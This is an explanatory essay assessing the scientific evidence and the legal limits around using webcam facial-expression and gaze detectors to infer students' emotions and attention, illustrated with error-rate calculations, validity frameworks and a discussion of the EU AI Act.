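"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" rates the reliability of spontaneous expressions as weak for adults in industrialised countries. It rates their specificity as unknown, because most studies don't report how often the expression appears without the emotion. The review found no study that measured spontaneous expressions during emotional events in remote societies.

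Validity is the hardest criterion to meet because no bodily measure identifies an emotion. In anger, for example, skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore compare faces with self-reports, or with their own assumptions about what a situation makes people feel. In one early study, babies scowled when experimenters took a biscuit away, and the researchers interpreted the scowls as anger. Members of the same team later concluded that such movements indicate distress in general.

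Barrett and colleagues argue that facial movements can carry meaning, but that this meaning depends heavily on the situation. In their view, a scowl is one of several expressions of anger, and people often scowl for reasons unrelated to anger.

Defenders of the basic-emotion view say they never claimed a perfect match between expressions and emotions. Keltner, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-author replied to Barrett in the press, pointing out that Darwin had claimed universality only for a specific set of expressions. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't justify a classifier that labels every scowl "angry", because such software relies on a simple version of the theory that its supporters reject.

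### How often the expected expression appears

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. On average, the full expected expression accompanied the emotion in 13% of cases, or 23% when partial expressions were also counted. The average correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and that of the expression was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

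Durán and Fernández-Dols conclude that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They point out that the association between emotion and expression is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects in social and personality psychology.

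Both readings are defensible. A correlation of 0.30 across many studies is good evidence that emotions and expressions are linked, but it is a weak basis for judging what one person feels. If the intensities of both are normally distributed, then in two randomly chosen episodes the stronger expression goes with the stronger emotion about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Measurement error probably makes the link between expression and emotion look weaker than it is. If the facial coding had a reliability of 0.80 and the self-reports 0.70, an observed correlation of 0.30 would imply a true correlation of 0.30/√(0.80 × 0.70), or about 0.40. If two cases were compared, the one with the stronger expression would then have the stronger emotion 63% of the time, which is still too low to infer emotion reliably from expression.

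Witkower and colleagues also criticise the main analyses for leaving out studies that compared the same person's face across emotions, and for not counting studies of amusement as studies of happiness. They expect including these studies would have made the effects larger. The first objection matters for webcam products because one that follows a student for weeks could compare each expression with that student's usual face.

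None of these figures measures how often a person making an expression feels the matching emotion. An expression that appears in only 23% of the moments when its emotion is present could still be a useful sign, as the laugh in the example above was at 20%, but it has to be very rare at other times. If an emotion is present 5% of the time and its expression appears in 23% of those moments, the expression must appear in fewer than 1.2% of all other moments for most of its appearances to coincide with the emotion. Scowls and smiles probably appear more often than that at other times.

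The link also differs between emotions. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, a study from June 2026, people watched emotional videos while software scored their faces. Positive expression scores correlated strongly with self-rated joy in both men and women, but negative expression scores had no significant correlation with self-rated sadness. The researchers suggest that people's faces moved too little during the sad videos for the software to detect. Someone studying alone at a laptop may often move their face as little. *More than just smiling*, from September 2026, reports that several positive emotions may also have distinguishable facial patterns when people express them spontaneously.

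### Is self-report the right comparison?

Another possible explanation for the weak correlations with self-reports is that expressions follow emotional processes that people don't fully experience. *How and Why Emotions are Expressed* (Nikolic, Kret and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of new papers on this question. One reviews 49 neuroscience articles and concludes that experience and expression are at least partly separable, and that control processes in the front of the brain affect how much of a feeling shows on the face. In another, Ralph Adolphs, a co-author of the 2019 critique, proposes that expressions are largely independent of conscious experience.

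van Heijst and colleagues similarly argue that the two main theories explain different things. On their account, basic-emotion theories explain emotions, as evolved reactions that other animals may share, while Barrett's theory of constructed emotion explains feelings, which the brain builds from past experience, the state of the body and the situation.

If a face can reveal an emotional reaction that its owner would not report, some of the science of expression could still hold. But this would not justify a product telling a teacher that a student "feels frustrated", because that is a claim about the student's experience. It would also make the product harder to check, since its developer could dismiss any conflicting self-report as a failure of self-knowledge.

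### Six million videos

The largest study in support of shared expressions, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020), covers 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each of 16 kinds of expression tended to occur in particular contexts. For example, "awe" was more common in videos with fireworks, "amusement" in videos of practical jokes, and "triumph" in videos of sport. The pattern of associations was 70% the same across 12 world regions.

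The 70% figure describes how similar the regions are to each other, not how often a face fits its situation. With millions of videos, even a very weak association between fireworks and awe would show up, and it could be equally weak in every region.

Software labelled both the faces and the contexts. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) explains that untrained annotators first labelled faces in short clips, and a network then learned to predict their labels from the face. A second network identified the context from each video's images, title and description. This second network could have been using the faces too, so the team repeated the analysis on another 3 million videos with a network that used only the text. The results were similar but slightly weaker, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer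 Game*.

This check doesn't remove every problem with how expressions were measured. The annotators were all English speakers in India, and they chose from emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl". Barrett warns in the same article that the annotators' beliefs may have influenced the model. They also saw the whole clip with one face highlighted, so fireworks in the background could have led them to choose "awe". The network received only the face as input, but it could have learned to use traces of the setting, such as coloured light on the skin. Because the same network scored clips from around the world, such an error could look like agreement between cultures.

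The study also did not measure what anyone felt, and Cowen told Scientific American that his team does not claim to infer feelings from facial movements. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a later study, does include self-reports. It analyses 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and finds 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish between emotional experiences. Software measured the faces in this study too, but the results are better evidence that expressions carry probabilistic information about feelings, because the study compares faces with people's own reports instead of with the setting.

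### How much expressions vary between cultures

Spontaneous expressions seem to differ less between cultures than posed ones. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026) reviews 21 studies and finds that spontaneous expressions are largely similar across cultures but differ in intensity and frequency. People in East Asian groups tended to tone down their expressions more. In studies of athletes, people from different cultures made similar expressions immediately after a win or a loss, and cultural norms affected their later expressions. A clip that starts two seconds later could therefore show a larger cultural difference.

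Posed expressions had more local features. One study of 22 emotions found a common core of movements and 104 cultural "accents", such as people in China lowering their heads more often.

An expression that is similar across cultures isn't necessarily a reliable sign of an emotion, because it could be equally uncommon during that emotion everywhere. Small differences in frequency also matter for a classifier. The review describes a study of 12 countries in which people in more individualist cultures furrowed their brows more often. A classifier that used brow furrowing to detect anger, with the same threshold everywhere, would report more anger in those countries even if people there were no angrier.

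People's readings of faces vary too, though the evidence is mixed:

- *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found 28 dimensions of expression with distinct meanings. For 12 emotion concepts, including anger, boredom and concentration, people in all six countries studied gave the same expressions directly equivalent labels.
- *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people in East Asian cultures often recognise the standard expressions of fear, surprise, anger and disgust less accurately than people in Western ones.
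- *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception in a semi-nomadic group in Tanzania.
- Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea did not label Ekman's photographs of the Fore as he had. They also read the wide-eyed, gasping face that is supposed to show fear as a threat, as Barrett and colleagues report.

These results concern what observers see in a face. Observers supply many of the labels used to train classifiers, so a model trained on one country's labels may label faces from other countries as observers in the first country would.

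### Polite smiles, concentrated scowls and moving mouths

People smile for social reasons as well as from happiness. In two studies of winning judo fighters, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lip corners. Many researchers have taken this smile as a sign of real happiness, but whether a fighter was interacting with the audience predicted it better than how happy the fighter reported being. People can also produce a Duchenne smile on purpose. *Faking It Isn’t Making It* argues that researchers need more recordings of everyday faces, partly because these include polite smiles and masked feelings.

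The way a smile moves may show more than its shape does. In *The portrait of Dorian Gray*, Straulino, Scarpazza and colleagues (2025) found that spontaneous smiles were smaller and slower than posed ones. They used high-definition 3D tracking, and a webcam may miss such differences. Comedy clips and videos of other people smiling produced the same pattern, so it may indicate spontaneous smiling in general rather than amusement in particular. A smile posed for an experimenter is also not the same as a polite smile to a colleague.

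Scowling is a less reliable sign of anger at a laptop, where people concentrate far more often than they get angry. Appraisal theories give one reason why concentration and anger look alike. They hold that single elements of an expression reflect how a person evaluates events (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019, *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*). A lowered brow might then show that someone has met a difficulty, whether it makes them angry or just makes them think.

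In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026), 20 people talked with a robot that tried to evoke different emotions. They kept serious, concentrated faces even when they reported positive emotions, which the researchers call a "poker face" effect. A language model that analysed what people said was more reliable than the expression classifier. The sample is small, but the setting is fairly similar to using a computer.

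Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, warn that classifiers can mistake focused people for angry or frustrated ones, but their results support this less strongly than the title suggests. They compared human observers' descriptions of people doing craft work with a robot to the output of an older expression classifier and two Gemini vision-language models. The wording of the older classifier's output was on average 0.43 more negative than the observers' descriptions, on a scale from −1 to 1. But its output was "neutral" in both published examples, so some of the difference may come from a lack of pleasant words rather than from labelling people as angry.

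The Gemini models' ratings were more positive than the observers' by 0.46 and 0.58, so they were no closer on average. The test also compared the software with observers, who may have misjudged what the workers felt.

Speech moves the mouth and brows without any change of emotion. This could greatly affect classifiers' results, since the five classifiers in the audit of children's photographs often labelled open mouths as "surprise". A developer could detect speech from the microphone and ignore those moments, but would then lose much of the data from any conversation.

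### What the situation adds

Context can change the most plausible reading of a face. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* gives the example of someone with a furrowed brow, squinting eyes and a downturned mouth who is reading a menu without their glasses.

That example is based on *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, in which actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios. One group of participants rated how much each scenario evoked each of 13 emotions. The actors used varied expressions for the same emotion, and only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. Another group rated the photographs, and their judgements of the emotion depended on whether they knew the scenario.

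The experiment shows that context influences judgements, but not that it makes them more accurate, since the actors may not have felt anything. The same caution applies to vision-language models that see the whole scene. When Hong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose a single emotion word, it matched the observers' descriptions slightly, but not significantly, better than the older classifier did. Much of its advantage came from naming objects in the scene.

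A model that relies on context can also replace one stereotype with another. It might learn that people at weddings are happy and people in exams are anxious, and be right most of the time without learning anything from the face. Adding context would then make it harder to detect a guest who is miserable at a wedding. Researchers could test whether the face adds anything by comparing the full model with one given the same scenes with the faces covered.

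### Looking at the page and thinking about it

Where a person looks is at best indirect evidence of what they are thinking about, even when a gaze tracker measures it accurately. Most readers have reached the bottom of a page and realised they had taken none of it in. People can also attend to something at the edge of their vision without moving their eyes.

Looking away can be a sign of effort. *Gaze aversion as a cognitive load management strategy in autism spectrum disorder* summarises experiments in which people rarely looked away from a conversation partner while listening, but often did while thinking about an answer. People who faced an interviewer on a video screen behaved the same way, according to *Effects of social gaze on visual-spatial imagination*, so this probably also happens in online lessons. Children even answer questions better when they look away, probably because it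 reduces distraction, and some researchers have proposed teaching them to do it in class.

The effect also occurs outside conversation. *The role of cognitive load in modulating social looking* reports three experiments with mobile eye trackers in which people looked less at another person when their mental task was more demanding. The reduction was specific to looks at the other person's head.

All of these experiments are about looking away from people. A learner who needs a diagram to solve a problem has a reason to keep looking at it, so the effect may be smaller for text and pictures than for a lecturer's face.

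A system that treats looking away as inattention could therefore be useful during a video but not after a question. Suppose 20% of students are inattentive at any time. During the video, 30% of inattentive students and 5% of attentive ones look away, a likelihood ratio of 6, so a student who looks away has a 60% chance of being inattentive. After a question, 40% of each group look away, some to daydream and others to think. The ratio is then 1, so a student who looks away has the same 20% chance of being inattentive as any other student.

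Looking away can also mean different things in different people. *Face-to-face interference in typical and atypical development* found that autistic people, like others, looked away more when thinking than when listening, but they looked away more than others did while listening. An attention tracker might therefore flag them as inattentive more often when they are following a lesson. The researchers suggest that autistic people may start working on the answer earlier, which would make those flags especially misleading.

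Eye movements seem to change somewhat when the mind wanders, but studies of detectors suggest that the change is small or inconsistent. In the classroom study by Hutt, Krasich and colleagues, a flag from the eye-tracker detector had a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, which raises the chance of mind wandering from 23% to about 27%. A detector using webcam gaze at home had a higher ratio, about 2.6, but missed most lapses.

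A detector could instead look for signs that a reader is processing the words. Readers normally look longer at rare words, and if they stopped doing so when their minds wandered, that would be more informative than whether their eyes were on the page. But Serrano-Carot and colleagues estimated that a webcam needs data from dozens of readers to detect even the normal effect reliably, so it is unlikely to show when the effect disappears in one reader over a few lines.

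## What evidence would make a score valid for a particular use?

To justify the claim "this score shows that the student was inattentive", a school needs evidence for every step from the video to its decision. Accuracy against labels covers only one of those steps, and webcam detectors of mind wandering do badly even on that step. When Bühler and colleagues tested their detectors on students watching a lecture at home, about three in four mind-wandering flags from one of the best networks were wrong. That error rate might be acceptable for a private reminder to reread a page, but not for a mark or a penalty.

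### Validity belongs to a claim

The most developed theory of what a score can justify comes from educational testing. *Validity*, the first chapter of the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, treats validity as a property of an interpretation for a particular use, not of the test itself. We therefore can't say whether an attention tracker is valid until someone specifies what its score means and how people will use it. AERA and NCME, two of the American bodies behind the *Standards*, say a joint committee has been revising the 2014 edition.

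This view owes much to the psychologist Samuel Messick, who in 1989 defined validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support both the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they base on them. Critics object that this definition mixes the question of what a score means with the question of whether anyone should use it.

The *Standards* partly separate harm from validity. The *Validity* chapter describes a personality test that predicts job performance but that some applicants find intrusive. An employer may drop the test for that reason, but the intrusion doesn't make its predictions wrong. Similarly, students might hate an attention tracker even if it is perfectly accurate. Harm counts against validity only if it comes from a fault in the measurement, such as when a tracker flags students because they sit in poor light.

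A score can be faulty because it misses part of what it should measure or because it is affected by something else. An attention score based on whether a student faces the screen has both faults, since it misses what the student is thinking about and is affected by fidgeting, bad light and a second monitor.

### From pixels to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this idea into a procedure: write down the claims on which a decision depends, then test each one. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* sets out his four inferences, called scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. For a webcam, it helps to split scoring in two:

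| Inference | What has to be true | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring, from video to measurements | The software found the right face and measured it correctly | Detection rates for each student, and a comparison with human coders on video from the same rooms |
| Scoring, from measurements to score | The classifier reproduces the labels for new people | A person-independent test with a threshold fixed in advance |
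| Generalisation | The same student in the same state would get a similar score on another day or camera | Repeated recordings under different conditions |
| Extrapolation | The score reflects where the student's attention was | Agreement with evidence that neither the classifier nor the annotators used |
| Implications | Acting on the score does more good than harm | A trial comparing outcomes with and without the score |

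Good evidence in one row doesn't reduce the need for evidence in the others. Most engagement papers address only the second row. Goldberg and colleagues' classroom model, for example, matched observers' ratings far better than it predicted knowledge test scores.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies measurement theory to computing. It distinguishes a construct, such as attention, from its operationalisation, the measurement that stands in for it. One of its examples is software that selected American patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Costs depend on access to care as well as on need, and Black patients had different past costs from white patients with similar needs. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Such a model can predict costs accurately and still select the wrong patients. An engagement classifier trained on observers'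 ratings has the same weakness, because it can predict the ratings accurately and still mismeasure attention.

Jacobs and Wallach propose checking reliability over time and seven aspects of validity. For an attention score, these would mean roughly the following:

- Test-retest reliability: a student who is equally attentive on Monday and Thursday gets similar scores. Their cautionary case is a teacher whose effectiveness score went from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year.
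- Face validity: the scores look plausible, so a sleeping student doesn't count as attentive.
- Content validity: the score covers what the school means by attention, including thought as well as posture.
- Convergent validity: it agrees with an established measure, such as thought probes. Agreement with another classifier trained on similar ratings would be false comfort.
- Discriminant validity: it doesn't follow unrelated things, such as glasses or skin tone.
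- Predictive validity: it predicts something outside the model, such as a quiz result.
- Hypothesis validity: it reproduces known findings, for example that minds wander less when a text is interesting.
- Consequential validity: the effects of using it are acceptable. Here they follow Messick more closely than the *Standards* do.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) uses the same framework to examine language models as judges. The framework would suit vision-language models that rate engagement just as well.

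The predictive check needs more students than a small pilot can provide. Bühler and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which mind wandering explained about 7% of the variation in learning outcomes, or a correlation of about −0.26. A study using self-reports would need about 110 students for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation. The home detector's estimates for each person correlated at 0.48 with self-reports. If that is their only link to learning, their expected correlation with test scores is about −0.13, and a study would need about 480 students for the same chance of detecting it. A school could conclude very little from a pilot with 30 students that found no relationship. If the pilot found a very strong relationship, the school should suspect that the software was picking up something else, such as illness.

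### What a single flag means

In the test on home lectures, students reported mind wandering at 17% of the probes. One of the networks that Bühler and colleagues tested detected 59.5% of those moments, and 25.1% of its flags were correct. For every 1,000 probes, that is 101 correct flags and 302 false alarms, so the network flagged 36% of the moments when students said they were attentive.

The second column below keeps these error rates but assumes that minds wander only 10% of the time, perhaps because the lecture is more interesting:

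| | 17% mind wandering | 10% mind wandering |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering and flagged | 101 | 60 |
| Wandering and missed | 69 | 40 |
| Attentive but flagged | 302 | 327 |
| Attentive and not flagged | 528 | 573 |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 15% |

A flag raises the chance that the student's mind was wandering from 17% to 25%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 12%. Saying "this student was inattentive" after a flag would be wrong about three times out of four at the original base rate, and more than five times out of six at the lower base rate.

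These figures are probably a little too favourable, because the researchers chose this network's threshold, 0.4, to give the best F1 on the same 15 people. At the default threshold of 0.5, the network would catch 39 of the 170 wandering moments and raise 98 false alarms, a third as many as at 0.4. Still, only 28.5% of its flags would be right.

At a base rate of 17%, a detector that caught 59.5% of wandering moments could falsely flag only about 1.4% of other moments if 90% of its flags were to be correct. This one falsely flags 36%, so a modest improvement wouldn't be enough.

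### What averaging repairs

Developers often answer that nobody has to act on a single flag. Jacobs and Wallach use height to explain when averaging helps. Each measurement is the true height plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ.

The mean of many height measurements approaches the true height if the errors average out to zero, as they might with a good ruler. But people exaggerate their height on dating websites, and men do so more often and by larger amounts than women. Averaging thousands of those reports gives a precise answer that is still too high.

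Repeated flags are weaker evidence of mind wandering if the detector tends to make the same error on the same student. Suppose a student's mind either wanders throughout a stretch of lecture or doesn't wander at all. If the detector's errors were independent, eight flags in a row would raise the chance of mind wandering from 17% to 91%. But if the detector classifies the student's ordinary reading face as mind wandering, that student could get eight flags in a row while paying close attention.

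For a group, the share of viewers flagged should be

0.364 + 0.231p,

where p is the share whose minds are wandering. A researcher who knows the error rates can work backwards from the flags to p. With 100 viewers, random error alone gives that estimate a standard error of about 21 percentage points. With 10,000 viewers it is about 2 points.

Errors that all viewers share don't shrink as more people watch. If small print makes people squint and raises the false-alarm rate from 36.4% to 40%, the calculation estimates that 30% of viewers' minds are wandering when only 17% are.

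### Four uses of the same score

| Use | What the score has to show | Cost of an error | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over a group to improve a lesson | Which passages lose more people | The author rewrites a good passage | The score ranks passages as self-reports do |
| Private prompt to the learner | This learner is more likely than usual to have drifted off | A short interruption | Better learning than with prompts at random moments |
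| Teacher dashboard | Which students need attention | The teacher helps the wrong student or thinks less of one | Error rates for individual students, and a trial of how teachers respond |
| Grading or discipline | This student was inattentive | An attentive student loses marks or faces punishment | Very few false alarms for every kind of student, and a way to contest the result |

Improving a lesson is the least demanding use of the detector. If the same people watch every passage, errors specific to each person largely cancel out when the lesson's author compares passages. For example, a student whose resting face causes false alarms will cause them throughout. Errors caused by something in a particular passage, such as small print, don't cancel out, so the author should check the worst-rated passages by asking some viewers about them.

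A private prompt can be useful even when most prompts are wrong, as long as wrong prompts do little harm. At the 17% base rate, prompting on a flag is worthwhile if the benefit of a correct prompt is more than three times the harm of a wrong one. For prompts at random moments, the benefit would have to be about five times the harm. The detector helps, but at a base rate of 10%, the ratio needed for flagged prompts rises to 5.5. Bühler and colleagues say the goal should be to support learners in regulating their own learning rather than to monitor or assess them.

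A dashboard is harder to justify. In a class of 30, the detector would flag about 12 students at any moment, of whom 9 would be paying attention, and it would miss 2 of the 5 whose minds were wandering. Averaging over the whole lesson removes much of the random error but not the errors caused by differences between faces. Suppose Anna's mind never wanders, but the detector flags her half the time because she frowns when she reads. Ben's mind wanders a quarter of the time, but the detector, with its usual error rates, flags him only 42% of the time, so the dashboard would show Anna as less attentive than Ben.

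If a school used these scores for grading, the errors would lead to penalties. Suppose it penalises anyone whom the software flags in more than half of a lesson's 60 checks. If errors are independent, a student whose mind wanders the usual 17% of the time has about a 5% chance of a penalty in each lesson, and a 63% chance of at least one over 20 lessons. Anna has a 45% chance of a penalty in each lesson. Real errors probably come in runs, which would make undeserved penalties more common for students like Ben.

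High stakes also change behaviour. Jacobs and Wallach describe American school districts that used unstable scores to decide whether teachers kept their jobs. Teachers, who often had no way to contest the scores, responded by teaching to the test. Students who lost marks for looking away would soon learn to stare at the camera, which would make the score an even worse measure of their attention.

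A school can also start using scores for a new purpose without deciding to, for instance if a teacher draws on what they remember from the dashboard when writing a report. Under the *Standards*, developers must supply evidence for the uses they intend, and a school that adopts the scores for another purpose must supply the evidence for that use itself.

### A local validation study

Schools don't always need a study of their own. In some areas of employment testing, many earlier studies give consistent results, and a small local study could be less informative than the existing evidence. The *Validity* chapter accepts relying on earlier studies when they are numerous, consistent and similar to the new situation. The evidence for webcam detectors of mind wandering meets none of these conditions, since the main test of transfer to the home had 15 participants.

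Suppose a university wants to prompt students during recorded lectures. It should first write down the claim, for example "a flagged student is at least twice as likely to be mind wandering as a student at a random moment", and say what result would make it abandon the plan. The detector above would fail this test, because the chance of mind wandering is 25% for a flagged student and 17% for a student at a random moment.

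The sample should come from the students who will use the system, on their own laptops and in their own rooms. It should include students with glasses, headscarves, ADHD or old cameras. If only volunteers with good equipment take part, the results will describe only them.

The university then needs a criterion, an independent measure to compare with the scores. Thought probes, which ask students at random moments whether their minds are wandering, are a reasonable choice. According to Bühler and colleagues, such self-reports correlate consistently with performance and are associated with bodily signals. Observers' ratings of the same video would be a poor criterion because they might share the software's mistakes. A question about the last minute of the lecture would add a second, imperfect check.

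The probes mustn't depend on the flags. If the university questioned only flagged students, it could tell how many flags were right but not how many lapses the software missed. It should also fix the model and threshold before the study. If it wants to adjust the threshold to local conditions, it can do so with data from half the students and report results for the other half.

With 200 students and 20 probes each, the university would have 4,000 answers, about 680 of them reports of mind wandering. Answers from the same student aren't independent, which multiplies the variance by roughly

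1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of answers per student and ρ is how strongly errors on the same student resemble each other. If ρ is 0.2, the 95% margins of error are about 4.5 points for the hit rate and 3.3 points for the false-alarm rate.

That is good enough for the whole group but not for small subgroups. If 20 of the 200 students wear headscarves, the margin on their false-alarm rate is more than 10 points, so the study could easily miss a serious problem. The university would need about 90 such students to reduce the margin to 5 points. It should publish the interval for each group, because "no significant difference" may mean only that the group was small.

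The results should include every probe, even those where the software found no face or the student didn't answer. The university should report how often either happened in each group, and how much the conclusions would change under the best and worst assumptions about the missing answers. It should also count students who refused to take part or couldn't start the software.

If the detector passes, the university still has to show that the prompts help. It could randomly assign students to get prompts triggered by flags, the same number of prompts at random moments, or no prompts, then compare how much each group remembers a few weeks later.

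A validation result applies to one version of the software in one setting. After each update, the university can run a stored set of consented recordings through the new version and see how many scores change. For a new course, age group or type of camera, it needs new recordings and probes.

### What European law allows

In the European Union, using a score may be illegal even when good evidence supports its validity. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* quotes the full wording.

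The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as images of the face, but not from written text. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains the reasons given in the Act's recitals. One is the unequal power between schools and students or employers and workers. Others are scientific: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. These correspond to three of the four criteria that Barrett and colleagues used to assess facial expressions.

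It is less clear whether inattention counts as an emotion. The recitals list emotions such as happiness, anger and embarrassment, and exclude physical states such as fatigue. They also exclude merely detecting a smile or a frown, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. But under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers assessing students' attention and motivation through emotion recognition, according to *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices in Education*, a summary on EPALE, the Commission's adult-education platform.

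*Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, goes further and gives "an AI system that monitors the attention of students and/or teachers" as an example of a banned system, without requiring that it recognise emotions. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and a detector that used only gaze might be legal on a narrow reading. A university that relied on that reading would take a considerable risk, even if it only sent private prompts or averaged the scores, because the software would still assess each student first.

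According to EPALE, online exams may use eye tracking to detect unauthorised material if it infers no emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban on inferring emotions covers exam software that does so only as a secondary function. *Teaching without emotions*, a legal commentary, argues that the ban also covers inferred intentions, such as a "likely intent to glance off-screen". The Dutch data protection authority agrees about intentions, though the legal article containing the ban mentions only emotions.

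The exceptions are narrow. The safety exception covers only protecting life and health, so an exam board couldn't use it to justify emotion recognition for preventing fraud. The medical exception doesn't cover general monitoring of stress or burnout. The guidelines also allow emotion recognition in role-play training if the results don't affect a student's certification, although this exception doesn't appear in the Act (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025).

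Some uses fall outside the ban. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists emotion detection in an online language course and in calls with customers. iMotions argues that university research is also outside it, because researchers aren't studying the participants in their role as students. That reading seems sensible, but iMotions sells face-analysis software and so has an interest in it.

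The EU AI Act treats any emotion recognition it doesn't ban as high-risk, which brings further duties. Software that monitors students for prohibited behaviour during tests is also high-risk, according to slides from Media and Learning (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The same law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept the ban on inferring emotions. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. These new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

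To compare error rates by ethnicity or disability, a school has to process sensitive personal data. The EU AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The EU has now extended that permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, which could help with local validation.

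### Companies that withdrew their products

Some companies stopped offering face analysis before the ban. In June 2022 Microsoft closed its emotion-recognition service to new customers and gave existing ones a year to stop using it. It also withdrew the functions that estimated age, gender and smiling. Microsoft cited privacy and the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, besides the doubts about generalisation that Suresh and colleagues report. It kept some of these functions in an app that describes the surroundings to blind people.

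HireVue, which sells software for job interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. It said facial analysis added little to what it could predict from their words.

These decisions are weak evidence about accuracy, since both companies were also under public pressure. But HireVue's reason suggests that any school or employer could test a webcam classifier before buying it by measuring how much facial data adds to information they already have, such as quiz answers or time spent on a page.
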